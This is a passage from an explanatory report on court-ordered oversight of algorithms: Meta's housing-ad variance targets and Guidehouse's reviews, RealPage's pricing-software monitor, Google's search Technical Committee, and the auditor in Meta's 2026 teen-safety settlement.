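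In an invented example, a housing ad with a bid of 2.00, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02 has a total value of 0.12 and loses to a rival ad worth 0.15. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total rises to 0.17 and the housing ad wins. A machine-learning model chooses whether to adjust the bid up or down, based on the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user. It does not receive the user's sex or race directly. The system keeps measuring and adjusting while the ad runs, and the advertiser never learns what adjustments it made.

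### The targets, with an example

Variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the ad's impressions:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers two groups for sex (men and women) and four for race and ethnicity (African American, Hispanic, White and other). The result is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. The court filing calls this measure the Earth Mover's Distance. The formula is the simple form of that measure, used when all groups are treated as equally far apart.

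Take two invented housing ads with 2,000 impressions each and the same baseline:

| Group | Eligible share | Ad A delivered | Ad B delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| White | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 9% |

Ad A's differences of 5, 2, 6 and 1 points add up to 14, so its variance is 7%. It passes the 10% limit but would fail a 5% limit. Ad B's differences of 10, 4, 15 and 1 points add up to 30, so its variance is 15% and it fails both limits. Matching the baseline would mean moving 300 of Ad B's 2,000 impressions from White users to the other groups.

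Ad B would not put Meta in breach, because the targets concern the share of ads that pass, which the parties call coverage. The targets that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed with the court took effect in three stages, and the last applied for the rest of the settlement. The two right-hand columns give coverage in two of the periods that the reviewer later checked.

| Ads and variance limit | Target by Apr 30, 2023 | Target by Aug 31, 2023 | Target by Dec 31, 2023 | Result, Sep–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
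|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000 impressions** | | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
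| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

If Meta ran 1,000 housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions each, at least 810 had to be within 10% on race, and the other 190 could miss that target by any amount. These criteria are still much firmer than the "reasonably designed" standard for the privacy programme in Facebook's 2012 order. Two people with the same data should reach the same answer about Meta's ads, whereas PwC had to judge the privacy programme against standards that Facebook had largely written.

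The targets cover only ads that Meta has identified as housing ads. Meta had to report every four months how often its checks missed a housing ad or wrongly labelled another ad as one. The settlement did not limit either error rate, unlike Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, which limits errors in its age checks.

### What Guidehouse checked and found

The settlement called for a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness whom neither side had already used in the case. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. If the department had refused, it could have proposed its own candidate, and the judge would have chosen if the two sides still disagreed. Meta paid the fees.

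Guidehouse was entitled to any information "necessary to verify compliance" with the targets, and the court could settle disputes over what that included. This gave Guidehouse broad access to evidence about the targets but no clear right to other information, such as the VRS's effect on advertisers' costs. If Meta marked information as confidential, Guidehouse could disclose it only to the government.

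Every four months, Meta reported its coverage and sent Guidehouse a dataset with one entry per housing ad. Each entry contained a scrambled identifier for the ad, the baseline impressions and the ad's own impressions for each group, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage. In both periods in the table, its figures matched Meta's, with a difference of 0.0% on every target.

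Exact agreement is good evidence that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but weak evidence that the impression counts were right, because both calculations started from the same counts. Imana and colleagues make this criticism, and add that Guidehouse ran no test ads of its own. But their description of a reviewer who "simply computes" the variance and coverage leaves out part of the work. Guidehouse also created a synthetic dataset of users and ads to test how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race, added noise and totalled the impressions. It used synthetic data because user-level data from the real periods was "not available".

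Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), issued on March 1 as the third report in the series, describes two problems that Meta found while looking into the results of the synthetic tests. The live system was set to sample 6,000 users per audience, but Guidehouse had been testing samples of 5,000. A fault had also left many live samples too small. Only about 73% of live samples contained all the users Meta had asked for, and about 10% contained less than three-quarters of them.

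This was the first period under the final targets, and Meta had met the 10% race targets by only 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, so a modest error could have turned a pass into a failure. Guidehouse estimated how far the smallest samples might have inflated coverage and concluded that the effect was smaller than Meta's margin on every target. Sampling data existed only for ads that ran between November 24 and December 31, so Guidehouse had to extrapolate to the rest of the four months. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on the fault having behaved much the same in September and October.

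By Guidehouse's fifth report (2024), dated October 30 and covering May to August, the margins on those race targets had grown to 3.7 and 4.5 points. Guidehouse still listed six observations. One was that Meta does not let a count fall below zero after adding privacy noise, which can lower the measured variance of ads with few impressions and so make coverage look better. Another was that Meta left some impressions out of the calculation, for example when it did not know the user's sex or when too few people lived in the user's area to estimate race reliably. Guidehouse judged that neither affected the result.

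Accounts differ on how much Guidehouse knew about the noise. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share its main privacy setting with the reviewer. Guidehouse states in its report that a January 6, 2023 agreement between the parties defines the noise parameters, and it cites that agreement repeatedly, so it probably had the parameters. They are not in the public court filing, so outsiders cannot work out how much the noise matters.

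Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and verified compliance each time. If it had been unable to verify compliance, Meta would have had to explain why and say how it planned to meet the targets in the next period. After two failures in a row, the parties could have started the settlement's dispute process, which allowed at least sixty days of talks before the government went to court. Neither happened in the periods with public reports.

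### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's internal data, so they bought ads as ordinary customers and ran each one twice, with and without the VRS. They could not run real housing ads without the VRS, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads and may reject ads from those who don't. So they used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance, and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch the VRS on.

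The researchers used six ads, tested each for both race and sex, and repeated every test on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their region. The researchers picked Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another so that they could infer viewers' race from their region.

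Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The VRS had a smaller effect on variance by sex because 15 of 18 ads were already within 5% without it.

This evidence supports Meta's claim that the system works, and Guidehouse could not have produced it from Meta's spreadsheets. The baseline is a weakness, though, because the researchers could not see Meta's real one and used the average delivery of all their VRS ads instead. This assumes that VRS delivery matches the real baseline on average. The assumption looks sound, since the researchers found that Black users made up 42% of the average VRS ad's delivery and 43% of the people Meta had matched to real accounts. Two other limits are harder to remove. The paired ads ran on separate audiences and may have faced different competition, and small ads in one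 state may not represent large national campaigns.

The same experiments showed drawbacks that the targets don't measure. With the VRS on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. For the hair product ad, which Meta's ordinary algorithm showed mostly to Black women, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six comparisons. The researchers call this "leveling down" because the gap narrows without either group gaining.

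They also tried dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. This generally reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. They conclude that the extra cost comes from how Meta built its system, and that fairness does not require it. They suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf using estimated race. But that would mean sorting individuals into campaigns by race, and the settlement describes using these estimates only for aggregate measurements, so the experiment does not show that Meta could have adopted the cheaper method under the same terms.

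### Meeting the targets without reaching more people

Imana and colleagues identify two other ways in which a platform could meet the targets and do little good. The first arises because the targets count impressions. If the baseline is half men and half women, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has zero variance. Real delivery is unlikely to be that lopsided, but no one could detect milder versions from the targets or Guidehouse's data, because neither includes the number of different people reached.

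The second comes from counting ads equally, so that an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. At the 10% limit, the race target allows Meta to leave out 19% of ads. Leaving out a random 19% would leave about 19% of impressions uncorrected, while leaving out the 19% with the most impressions would leave 79% uncorrected.

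This calculation shows only what the terms allow, and there is no evidence that Meta favoured small ads. The gap is one of the easier ones to close. Guidehouse already had the number of impressions for each ad, so it could have compared the sizes of the ads that passed and failed, as the researchers recommend. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would have addressed the problem more directly. Covering reach and cost would have required new data from Meta, and probably a change to the settlement.

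Some critics doubt that adjusting bids is the right remedy. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), published by the advocacy group Upturn, recommends asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance. Imana and colleagues likewise suggest letting people turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. Neither option would guarantee a balanced audience, but people could use either without waiting for a reviewer to find a problem.

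### Meta's position and the end of the term

Meta presents the VRS as an advance that it built over more than a year of work with the government. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president for civil rights, wrote that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving but that the company could not wait for a consensus. He also stressed the privacy protections. Later updates to the post cite Guidehouse's findings as confirmation that Meta had met its commitments. Meta's technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports significant reductions in variance in simulations and in live tests that compared results with and without the system.

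In October 2023 Meta announced that it had gone beyond the settlement by extending the VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States, where it had no agreed targets and no reviewer checked the results. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product ad. When the ad was labelled as housing, Black users' share of its delivery was 43–44%, close to the baseline. When it was labelled as employment or credit, their share was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% without the VRS, and the variance stayed above 10%.

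Testing one ad on three audiences provides limited evidence, and the experiment does not show whether the binding targets, the reviewer or some technical difference explains the gap. Still, the system performed much better in the one area where Meta had to meet published targets. Meta has not published targets for the other two areas, so there is no stated standard for judging its voluntary effort there.

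The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no request to end it early, and there seems to be no public account of an extension or of what Meta did with the VRS afterwards. The settlement did not require anyone to publish the reports on the reviews, and the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists none for any period after August 2024, which leaves almost two years of the term without a published result.

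The settlement's expiry also ends the duties that made the reviews possible. Under its terms, the court then loses its authority over the case, and Meta no longer has to keep the information it gave Guidehouse. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lapses too, but the government permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement. It could sue over later conduct, but it would have to prove a violation of the Fair Housing Act, whereas under the settlement it could have pointed to a missed target.

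## Rent-setting software and Google Search: monitors in antitrust judgments

Guidehouse judged Meta's housing ads mainly from figures that Meta supplied. Two antitrust cases go further and allow outsiders to see source code. One concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the other concerns Google Search. In both cases the outsiders' job is to protect competition. RealPage's monitor checks whose data the software uses, and Google's Technical Committee helps rivals get Google's data and search results. Neither has to assess whether an algorithm is safe, accurate or fair to people.

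### How RealPage used landlords' data

Advertised rents are public, but a landlord's competitors normally can't see what its tenants agreed to pay after discounts, how many leases are about to end or how many apartments are empty. A landlord who knew that the building across the street was nearly full would have less reason to cut its own rents.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court and the public, describes how RealPage collected this kind of information from competing landlords. Landlords use programs such as RealPage's OneSite to collect rent, manage leases and track repairs. Two of RealPage's pricing products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on data from these programs, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on data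 that landlords typed in themselves, some of it confidential.

AI Revenue Management has three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord has approved a new rent offer and one after. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the building, and then recommends a price. Rules called guardrails could override the models, and the department alleged that these guardrails tended to push rents above the competitive level.

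The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that competing landlords were basing their prices on a common model that used their rivals' confidential data. RealPage also hosted meetings where landlords allegedly discussed pricing strategies. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station. RealPage settled with the department without admitting wrongdoing.

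### The limits on data

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on November 24, sets separate limits for training, when RealPage analyses past data to build its models, and run time, when the software produces a price for a particular building.

At run time, the software may use public data and the owner's confidential data but, with two exceptions, not confidential data from other owners. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may fill the gap with data from another owner's building in a different urban area, but it can't use the same substitute for two owners in one area. RealPage may also keep using some results of market surveys conducted before September 30, 2024.

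RealPage may train its models on other owners' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. It may use confidential rent figures to train only one of its three existing models, the one that predicts renewals after a rent offer. The three existing models may not distinguish between places more finely than by state, and any new model trained on confidential data may not distinguish between places within the country at all. RealPage had 180 days to retrain its models on data that meets these rules.

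Suppose RealPage introduces a model on January 1, 2027. It may train the model on a copy of its lease database from September 1, 2025 without checking which leases are still running, because the judgment treats every lease in a copy at least 16 months old as inactive. If it uses a copy from December 1, 2025, it has to remove any lease still running, such as an 18-month lease signed that November. The 16-month rule leaves a slight gap, since RealPage could keep a two-year lease signed in August 2025 in the older copy even though it would still be running. The department responds that only about 7% of leases last more than 12 months.

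The judgment also changes some of the software's features. Landlords must be free to reject a recommended price, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting it. If the software limits how far a recommendation can move in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases.

Like Meta's housing targets, most of these rules leave little room for judgement, but they mostly concern the software's inputs, whereas Meta's targets concerned outputs. If rents in a city kept rising together after RealPage had followed every rule, the monitor would still have to report that the company had complied. As a partial remedy, the department has five years in which it can reopen the case and ask for further relief if it decides that the judgment has not fully fixed the original problem.

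### What RealPage's monitor may see

The department chooses the monitor "in its sole discretion", subject to the court's approval. RealPage may suggest three candidates, but the department can pick someone else. RealPage may not oppose the appointment and must pay the monitor. Facebook, by contrast, picked its own assessor, subject to the FTC's approval.

The monitor may inspect the pricing products' code and pseudocode (a plain-language description of a program's steps). RealPage must also provide documents showing how it trains its models, how the software sets prices at run time and whether it uses or shares confidential data. The monitor can interview current and former staff, and RealPage may not retaliate against anyone who talks. These rights are subject to legal privilege and "reasonable protection" for trade secrets.

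Code is good evidence for the run-time rules, because if the program that produces prices has no way to read other owners' records, it can't be using them. Training is harder to check this way because the model depends on the data RealPage actually gave it. Even if the training code contains the right 12-month filter, the monitor would have to trace that data back to particular leases. The monitor's listed powers cover documents about training but not the training data or the trained models, although the general right to see RealPage's "books, records, and facilities" probably covers both. The list also doesn't mention running the software on invented buildings to see how its prices respond.

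RealPage can do little to obstruct the monitor's work. It can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance, and must do so within 20 days. If the two sides disagree about the monitor's work plan, the department decides. The monitor can also speak to the judge privately, for example if RealPage doesn't pay.

The monitor reports to the department once a year, with the first report due six months after the department approves the work plan. If the department goes to court over a breach, it only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. The public may never see the reports, because the department can disclose them only in legal proceedings or where the law requires it. Guidehouse's reports on Meta, by contrast, were public for several of the periods it reviewed.

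The monitor serves for three years from the date of the final work plan, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it after four. If it runs its full term and the monitor starts promptly, RealPage will have no monitor for roughly the last two years with the full extension, or closer to four without it. RealPage's own compliance officer and the department, which can still inspect the code, would then check compliance.

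A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement binds only RealPage and the federal government. After the approval, North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's own case was continuing.

### The landlords' judgments

Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, manages more than 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. The *Final Judgment* (2026) against it, entered on March 2 by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, has stricter terms than RealPage's. Greystar may not use software that draws on other owners' confidential data at run time or that was trained on such data, however old the data is.

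A later clause lets Greystar use any product that complies with RealPage's judgment, which removes much of the difference. If RealPage had not settled, a monitor would have had to certify its software before Greystar could rely on it. Now that the court has approved RealPage's judgment, Greystar can use RealPage's products without a certificate. RealPage's monitor has therefore become the main outside check on that software for Greystar too, and any weakness in the monitor's work would also affect RealPage's customers.

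If Greystar buys pricing software from another company, that company must certify that the product follows the rules, but nobody independent has to test the software first. The certificate is a management assertion from a vendor that wants to make a sale. It may still deter false claims, and it gives the department a document to use against the vendor.

LivCor, a Chicago landlord with its own pricing software, settled separately with the department and with nine states. The states' terms are in the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), which the parties filed on June 18. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that the judge had entered the judgment by June 26. LivCor denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $7 million and accepted four years of restrictions in those states.

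LivCor's software may not use confidential data from outside landlords at run time or in training. LivCor also sets rents for buildings with different owners, and it may not combine those owners' confidential data to do so. In training, it may pool some information from all these buildings to predict supply and demand, but not rents, discounts or occupancy rates.

The states' settlement with LivCor also protects them if the Justice Department loses interest. If the department gets a monitor for LivCor, the states receive copies of the monitor's reports. If the department decides not to seek one, stops enforcing the monitoring terms or loses its monitor for any reason, the states can ask the court for a monitor on the same terms, and LivCor has promised not to oppose them. They have the same right if the court has not finally approved the federal settlement by December 23, 2026. The Justice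 Department (2025) filed that settlement a year before the deadline, and it was still awaiting final approval when the states filed theirs.

The states have weaker inspection rights. They can join the department's inspections and get copies of what it receives, but they can't demand more than the department does unless the federal settlement misses the same deadline.

The latest of these settlements relies least on a monitor. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a Dallas landlord, the court will appoint a monitor only if the company uses another firm's software without the required certificate or if a court finds it has broken the judgment in some other way. The department may inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing software, at the company's expense once a year, and may ask for documents that show how the company trains it. This could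 work if the department uses its powers. But violations involving training data are hard to detect from outside the company, and a monitor appointed only after a court has found a violation can't help discover it.

| Federal or state judgment | Status | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage, federal | Approved in May 2026 | Three years, plus up to 18 months |
| Greystar, federal | Entered March 2, 2026 | The judgment provides for one; RealPage's products no longer need its certificate |
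| LivCor, federal | Filed December 23, 2025; awaiting final approval in June 2026 | If the department seeks one and the court agrees |
| LivCor, nine states | Entered in June 2026 | The states may seek one if federal monitoring falls away |
| Willow Bridge, federal | Filed July 6, 2026 | Only after use of uncertified software or a court finding of another violation |

Greystar also agreed to pay $7 million to the same nine states. That settlement still needed the court's approval when the judge entered the federal judgment in March.

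### Google's Technical Committee

RealPage's monitor must mostly check whether the company has stopped certain practices. The judgment against Google requires the company to build something new for its rivals, and a committee of experts will help decide what to build.

Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. His final judgment of December 2025, which runs for six years, requires Google to share parts of its search index and data on how people use its search engine. Google must also syndicate search results and text ads, which means supplying them to competitors to show to their own users.

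The Technical Committee has five members, who together need expertise in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, artificial intelligence, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage as chair, the group of states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, and Google chose Professor John Abowd, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026). Mehta appointed the three on January 21, 2026. They propose the other two members, either side can object, and the court makes the appointments. Google thus directly chooses one of the five members, whereas RealPage can only suggest names.

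The committee helps the plaintiffs write the licences under which rivals will receive data and search results. It also advises on privacy safeguards, investigates complaints, monitors whether Google complies and assesses the rivals. To become a "Qualified Competitor", a rival must meet data-security standards that the committee recommends and agree to regular audits by the committee. It must also pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising.

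Access to algorithms matters most for the advertising auction, which determines which text ads people see and what advertisers pay. Google must periodically tell the committee and the plaintiffs what it has changed in the auction and whether it has disclosed each change publicly. Without access to the underlying system, the committee would find it hard to tell whether a report was incomplete.

### Pay, secrecy and source code

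The two sides first disagreed about how much work the job involves. In a joint report of February 6, the department and the states argued that members should work full time and earn salaries comparable to those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google, which pays the committee's costs, wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses in the case. It also wanted one-year terms, while the government proposed renewable three-year terms. Google's lawyer argued that the heaviest work would come in the first year and that the company should then be able to revisit the pay. Mehta asked whether annual terms would mean negotiating pay again less than a year into the job.

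Google's prediction about the workload is plausible, since much of the design work comes early. One-year terms would still be risky, because a member who had to negotiate with Google every year might hesitate to offend it. The three members signed their service agreements by March 30, but the pay and term they accepted are not in the public record.

The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed jointly with the states on May 4, shows that more than two months passed between the members' appointment and the date they could fully start work. This was largely because the parties were negotiating contracts for services, confidentiality and indemnity. The members then formed a legal entity and hired a financial controller and a head of human resources. They sent Google their first invoices on April 8 and confirmed receipt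 of payment on April 28.

Under the confidentiality agreement, the committee must write a plan for protecting the information it collects. The plaintiffs approve the plan, and Google can object in court. On April 2 the plaintiffs told Google that the committee wanted the company's recommendations on security standards, a list of relevant laws and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. According to the plaintiffs, Google had provided none of these by May 4, although it had told them it knew which employee to offer for the interview. The filing does not include Google's account.

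The parties also disagreed about whether Google and its lawyers could see confidential information that other companies give the committee, and asked Mehta on May 1 to decide. A rival that wants Google's data may have to reveal its product plans to the committee, or complain about Google while depending on it for search results.

Each member must sign a separate agreement to see Google's source code. Google sent its first draft of this agreement on April 14, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it on May 4, five months after the final judgment. Both sides had let it wait because the members did not need the code to choose their colleagues. But the committee will need the code to study the ad auction, and the plaintiffs called it "imperative" to finish the agreement.

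Google delivered ordinary documents faster. On April 27 the committee demanded information about Google's existing syndication agreements, and Google provided a first set of documents four days later.

### The Microsoft precedent

Google's committee is modelled on the one set up in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft two decades earlier. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what made Microsoft's committee useful and recommends how to set up Google's. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published the report in April. The report's contributors include people from the search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which could both benefit from strict enforcement against Google.

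The Microsoft committee worked at the company's offices and could read source code, interview employees and test products. Arnao and colleagues credit much of the committee's success to this access. An engineer who can read the code, run the product and question the person who wrote it has three ways to check the same claim. The RealPage judgment gives the monitor clear rights to the code and the staff but does not expressly mention product tests.

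Microsoft's committee also turned vague language in the decree into benchmarks. A court can order a company to make its products work with those of its rivals, but engineers still have to decide which functions to test and how many failures are too many. Without those decisions, a judge has no good way to settle a dispute between the company and its rivals over whether it has complied. Microsoft's committee developed its benchmarks while the decree was in force, whereas the Justice Department and Meta negotiated numerical targets for housing ads before the reviewer began work.

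Google's committee must help determine whether the data-sharing system is "fully functional" and advise the court on how often Google should send the data. Monthly data might be good enough for searches about medieval history but nearly useless for searches about last night's football results. The judgment also limits the share of a rival's searches that can use Google's syndicated results, and the limit tightens over time. Companies don't commonly measure that share, so the committee will have to help work out how to measure it.

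Arnao and colleagues favour a powerful committee, but they have no similar case without one to compare with Microsoft's, so it is hard to tell how much the committee contributed. Their practical argument is stronger, because somebody has to decide what the vague terms mean, and an assessor without technical access would depend on the company's account of what is feasible.

### The institute's recommendations and the work so far

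Arnao and colleagues want the committee to operate like a small technical organisation instead of an advisory panel. They recommend that it hire engineers with hands-on experience and specialists in areas such as product management and contract law, because five people can't cover everything the job requires. They also want it to have a predictable annual budget so that it doesn't need approval for each expense. They expect staffing to vary, with intensive work on licences and certification at the start and steady auditing later. This partly supports Google's argument about the first-year workload, but not its proposal for one-year terms.

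They also recommend that the committee look for problems before rivals complain. Google's compliance officer would regularly report how long competitors waited for access, how much data they received, how quickly it arrived and what complaints they made. The committee would test Google's systems before approving them and set benchmarks for their performance afterwards. The tests are the more important part of this proposal because the officer's numbers would still be management assertions.

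The paper proposes a standard procedure for complaints and protection against retaliation. It would treat a dispute that lasts more than 30 days as a presumptive problem and take it to the court if Google caused the delay. Its licence terms would charge rivals only the extra cost of supplying them with data, and would give them search results as quickly as Google's own products get them. Citing European competition cases, it argues that Google has an incentive to exploit procedural gaps and to offer designs that comply formally but work poorly. Google would presumably dispute that, and the months of negotiation in the American case could also reflect ordinary caution about valuable code and users' private data.

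The committee has adopted, or had already begun, some of the institute's proposals. By May it was drafting the annual budget and complaint-handling plan that its service agreement required. Google will receive a copy of the budget, but only the plaintiffs approve it. The parties were still discussing how much detail the committee must give when it asks for money, and how much notice Google should get before the committee hires staff.

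The plaintiffs also interviewed and rejected Google's first candidate for internal compliance officer, then in March approved Terry Morrison-Wells, head of enterprise risk management at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The committee had little to monitor by then, because only the judgment's restrictions on Google's contracts had taken effect, on February 3. Later that month, Google's lawyers said the company believed it had complied, and the plaintiffs obtained one recent contract to check for themselves. The data-sharing and syndication duties still needed licences, safeguards and approved competitors.

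On May 1 the three members named their choices for the last two seats, and the plaintiffs had until May 18 to ask the court to appoint them. A draft licence for data sharing was due by August 3. The plaintiffs expected competitors to start receiving data and search results in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Mehta had included about a year for setup in the six-year term.

Both sides' appeals were pending as of April 2026, and neither side had asked to pause the preparatory work. If Google wins its appeal of the ruling that it broke the law, the committee could lose its legal basis before it has examined an algorithm. If the plaintiffs win more extensive remedies, the committee may have to design and check a larger system than it is now preparing for.

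## Meta's 2026 settlement with the states: an auditor who approves the metrics

In August 2026 Meta agreed to let an outside auditor check how well it protects teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Unlike Guidehouse, which checked Meta's housing ads against an agreed formula, this auditor can also set or approve the metrics.

The states sued Meta in 2023. According to News From The States, they alleged that the company had deliberately built addictive features into its platforms, knew that these were seriously harming children's mental health and misled the public about the harm. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led the trial, which began in Oakland in August 2026. Meta settled the following week without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay $17 billion to end claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Associated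 Press). Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

### Choosing the auditor and getting the evidence

Under the agreement's "Accountability" section, Meta and a "State Committee" choose the auditor together. The committee is a bipartisan group of up to six attorney general offices, and the auditor must be "mutually approved", independent and qualified, according to Tech Policy Press. Each side can therefore block the other's candidate, which gives the states more influence than the FTC had over Facebook's assessor but less than the Justice Department has over RealPage's monitor. Meta pays the auditor's fees.

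The auditor had not been chosen when the settlement was announced. The California Attorney General, whose office led the case, described the auditor as someone Meta "will bring on". Joint selection could take a while, especially if the candidates who know Meta's systems best have worked for the company or testified against it.

A work plan sets out what the auditor will examine. The auditor may see records that are not legally privileged, interview Meta's staff and use its systems. It can also get both raw and aggregated data, which is much better than what Guidehouse received. Suppose Meta reports that 99% of teenagers' accounts got no notifications during school hours. From the totals alone, the auditor could check only the arithmetic. It would need the raw records to discover that Meta had left out every account whose time zone it didn't know.

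The auditor's requests go through a Meta employee. This is useful in a company of Meta's size, because an outsider may not know which team holds a particular dataset or what the company calls it. But Meta also learns what the auditor is looking for, and one person gets the chance to delay or narrow a request. The auditor's right to speak to staff is a partial safeguard, since an engineer may mention a dataset that the official reply omitted. The agreement's protection against retaliation makes it less risky for staff to speak openly.

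Privilege could be harder to overcome. If Meta's lawyers commission an internal study of a failing safety feature, the company may argue that the study is legal advice and withhold it. The auditor could still ask for the underlying data and repeat the analysis, but only if the auditor knows what to look for. The agreement has a procedure for disputes.

The auditor can also talk freely to the states, so it can warn them about a problem, such as slow replies, before it writes a formal report. Ernst & Young's trouble at Twitter shows that private conversations with an enforcer can lead to accusations of pressure. But the states helped choose this auditor and are entitled to hear from it, so Meta would find it harder to object to the contact. Confidentiality rules cover the information Meta provides, and the public gets summaries. The usefulness of these summaries will depend largely on whether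 they include the error rates and the methods behind them, the kind of detail the FTC redacted from Protiviti's report.

### Measuring errors in age estimation

Almost every protection in the agreement depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks on its apps at night and muted notifications during school hours. A 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult gets none of these. Since some users give a false age, Meta also relies on models that estimate age from other information about the account.

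These models are the main automated systems that the auditor will examine. They detect users under 18, so that the protections apply, and find children under 13, whom Meta must remove. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* notes that the agreement sets numerical limits for accuracy. This is firmer than the FTC's order against Rite Aid, which set no maximum error rate.

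A ceiling means little until someone decides how to measure the error. Take an invented group of one million accounts that all claim to belong to adults, of which 50,000 really belong to teenagers. A model sorts them as follows:

| | Really under 18 | Really an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Model treats as a teenager | 45,000 | 47,500 |
| Model treats as an adult | 5,000 | 902,500 |

The model misses 10% of the teenagers and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. Because 95% of these accounts belong to adults, just over half of the accounts it restricts are theirs. It sorts 94.75% of all accounts correctly. If the metric were overall accuracy, Meta could raise its score to 95% by flagging nobody, since every adult account would then be sorted correctly.

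The auditor therefore has to look at both kinds of error separately, because reducing one usually increases the other. Such models typically produce a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats someone as a teenager. If Meta lowers that threshold, it will identify more teenagers but also mistake more adults for teenagers, and those adults may then have to prove their age. Meta could easily meet a limit on only one kind of error by allowing more of the other.

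Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. A model may easily tell a 14-year-old from a 40-year-old but do badly with 17- and 18-year-olds. If the test sample contains mostly 40-year-olds, the rate of wrongly restricted adults will look low. When removing children under 13, the difficult cases are 12- and 13-year-olds, and an error rate for all children would be a poor measure of the model's accuracy on them.

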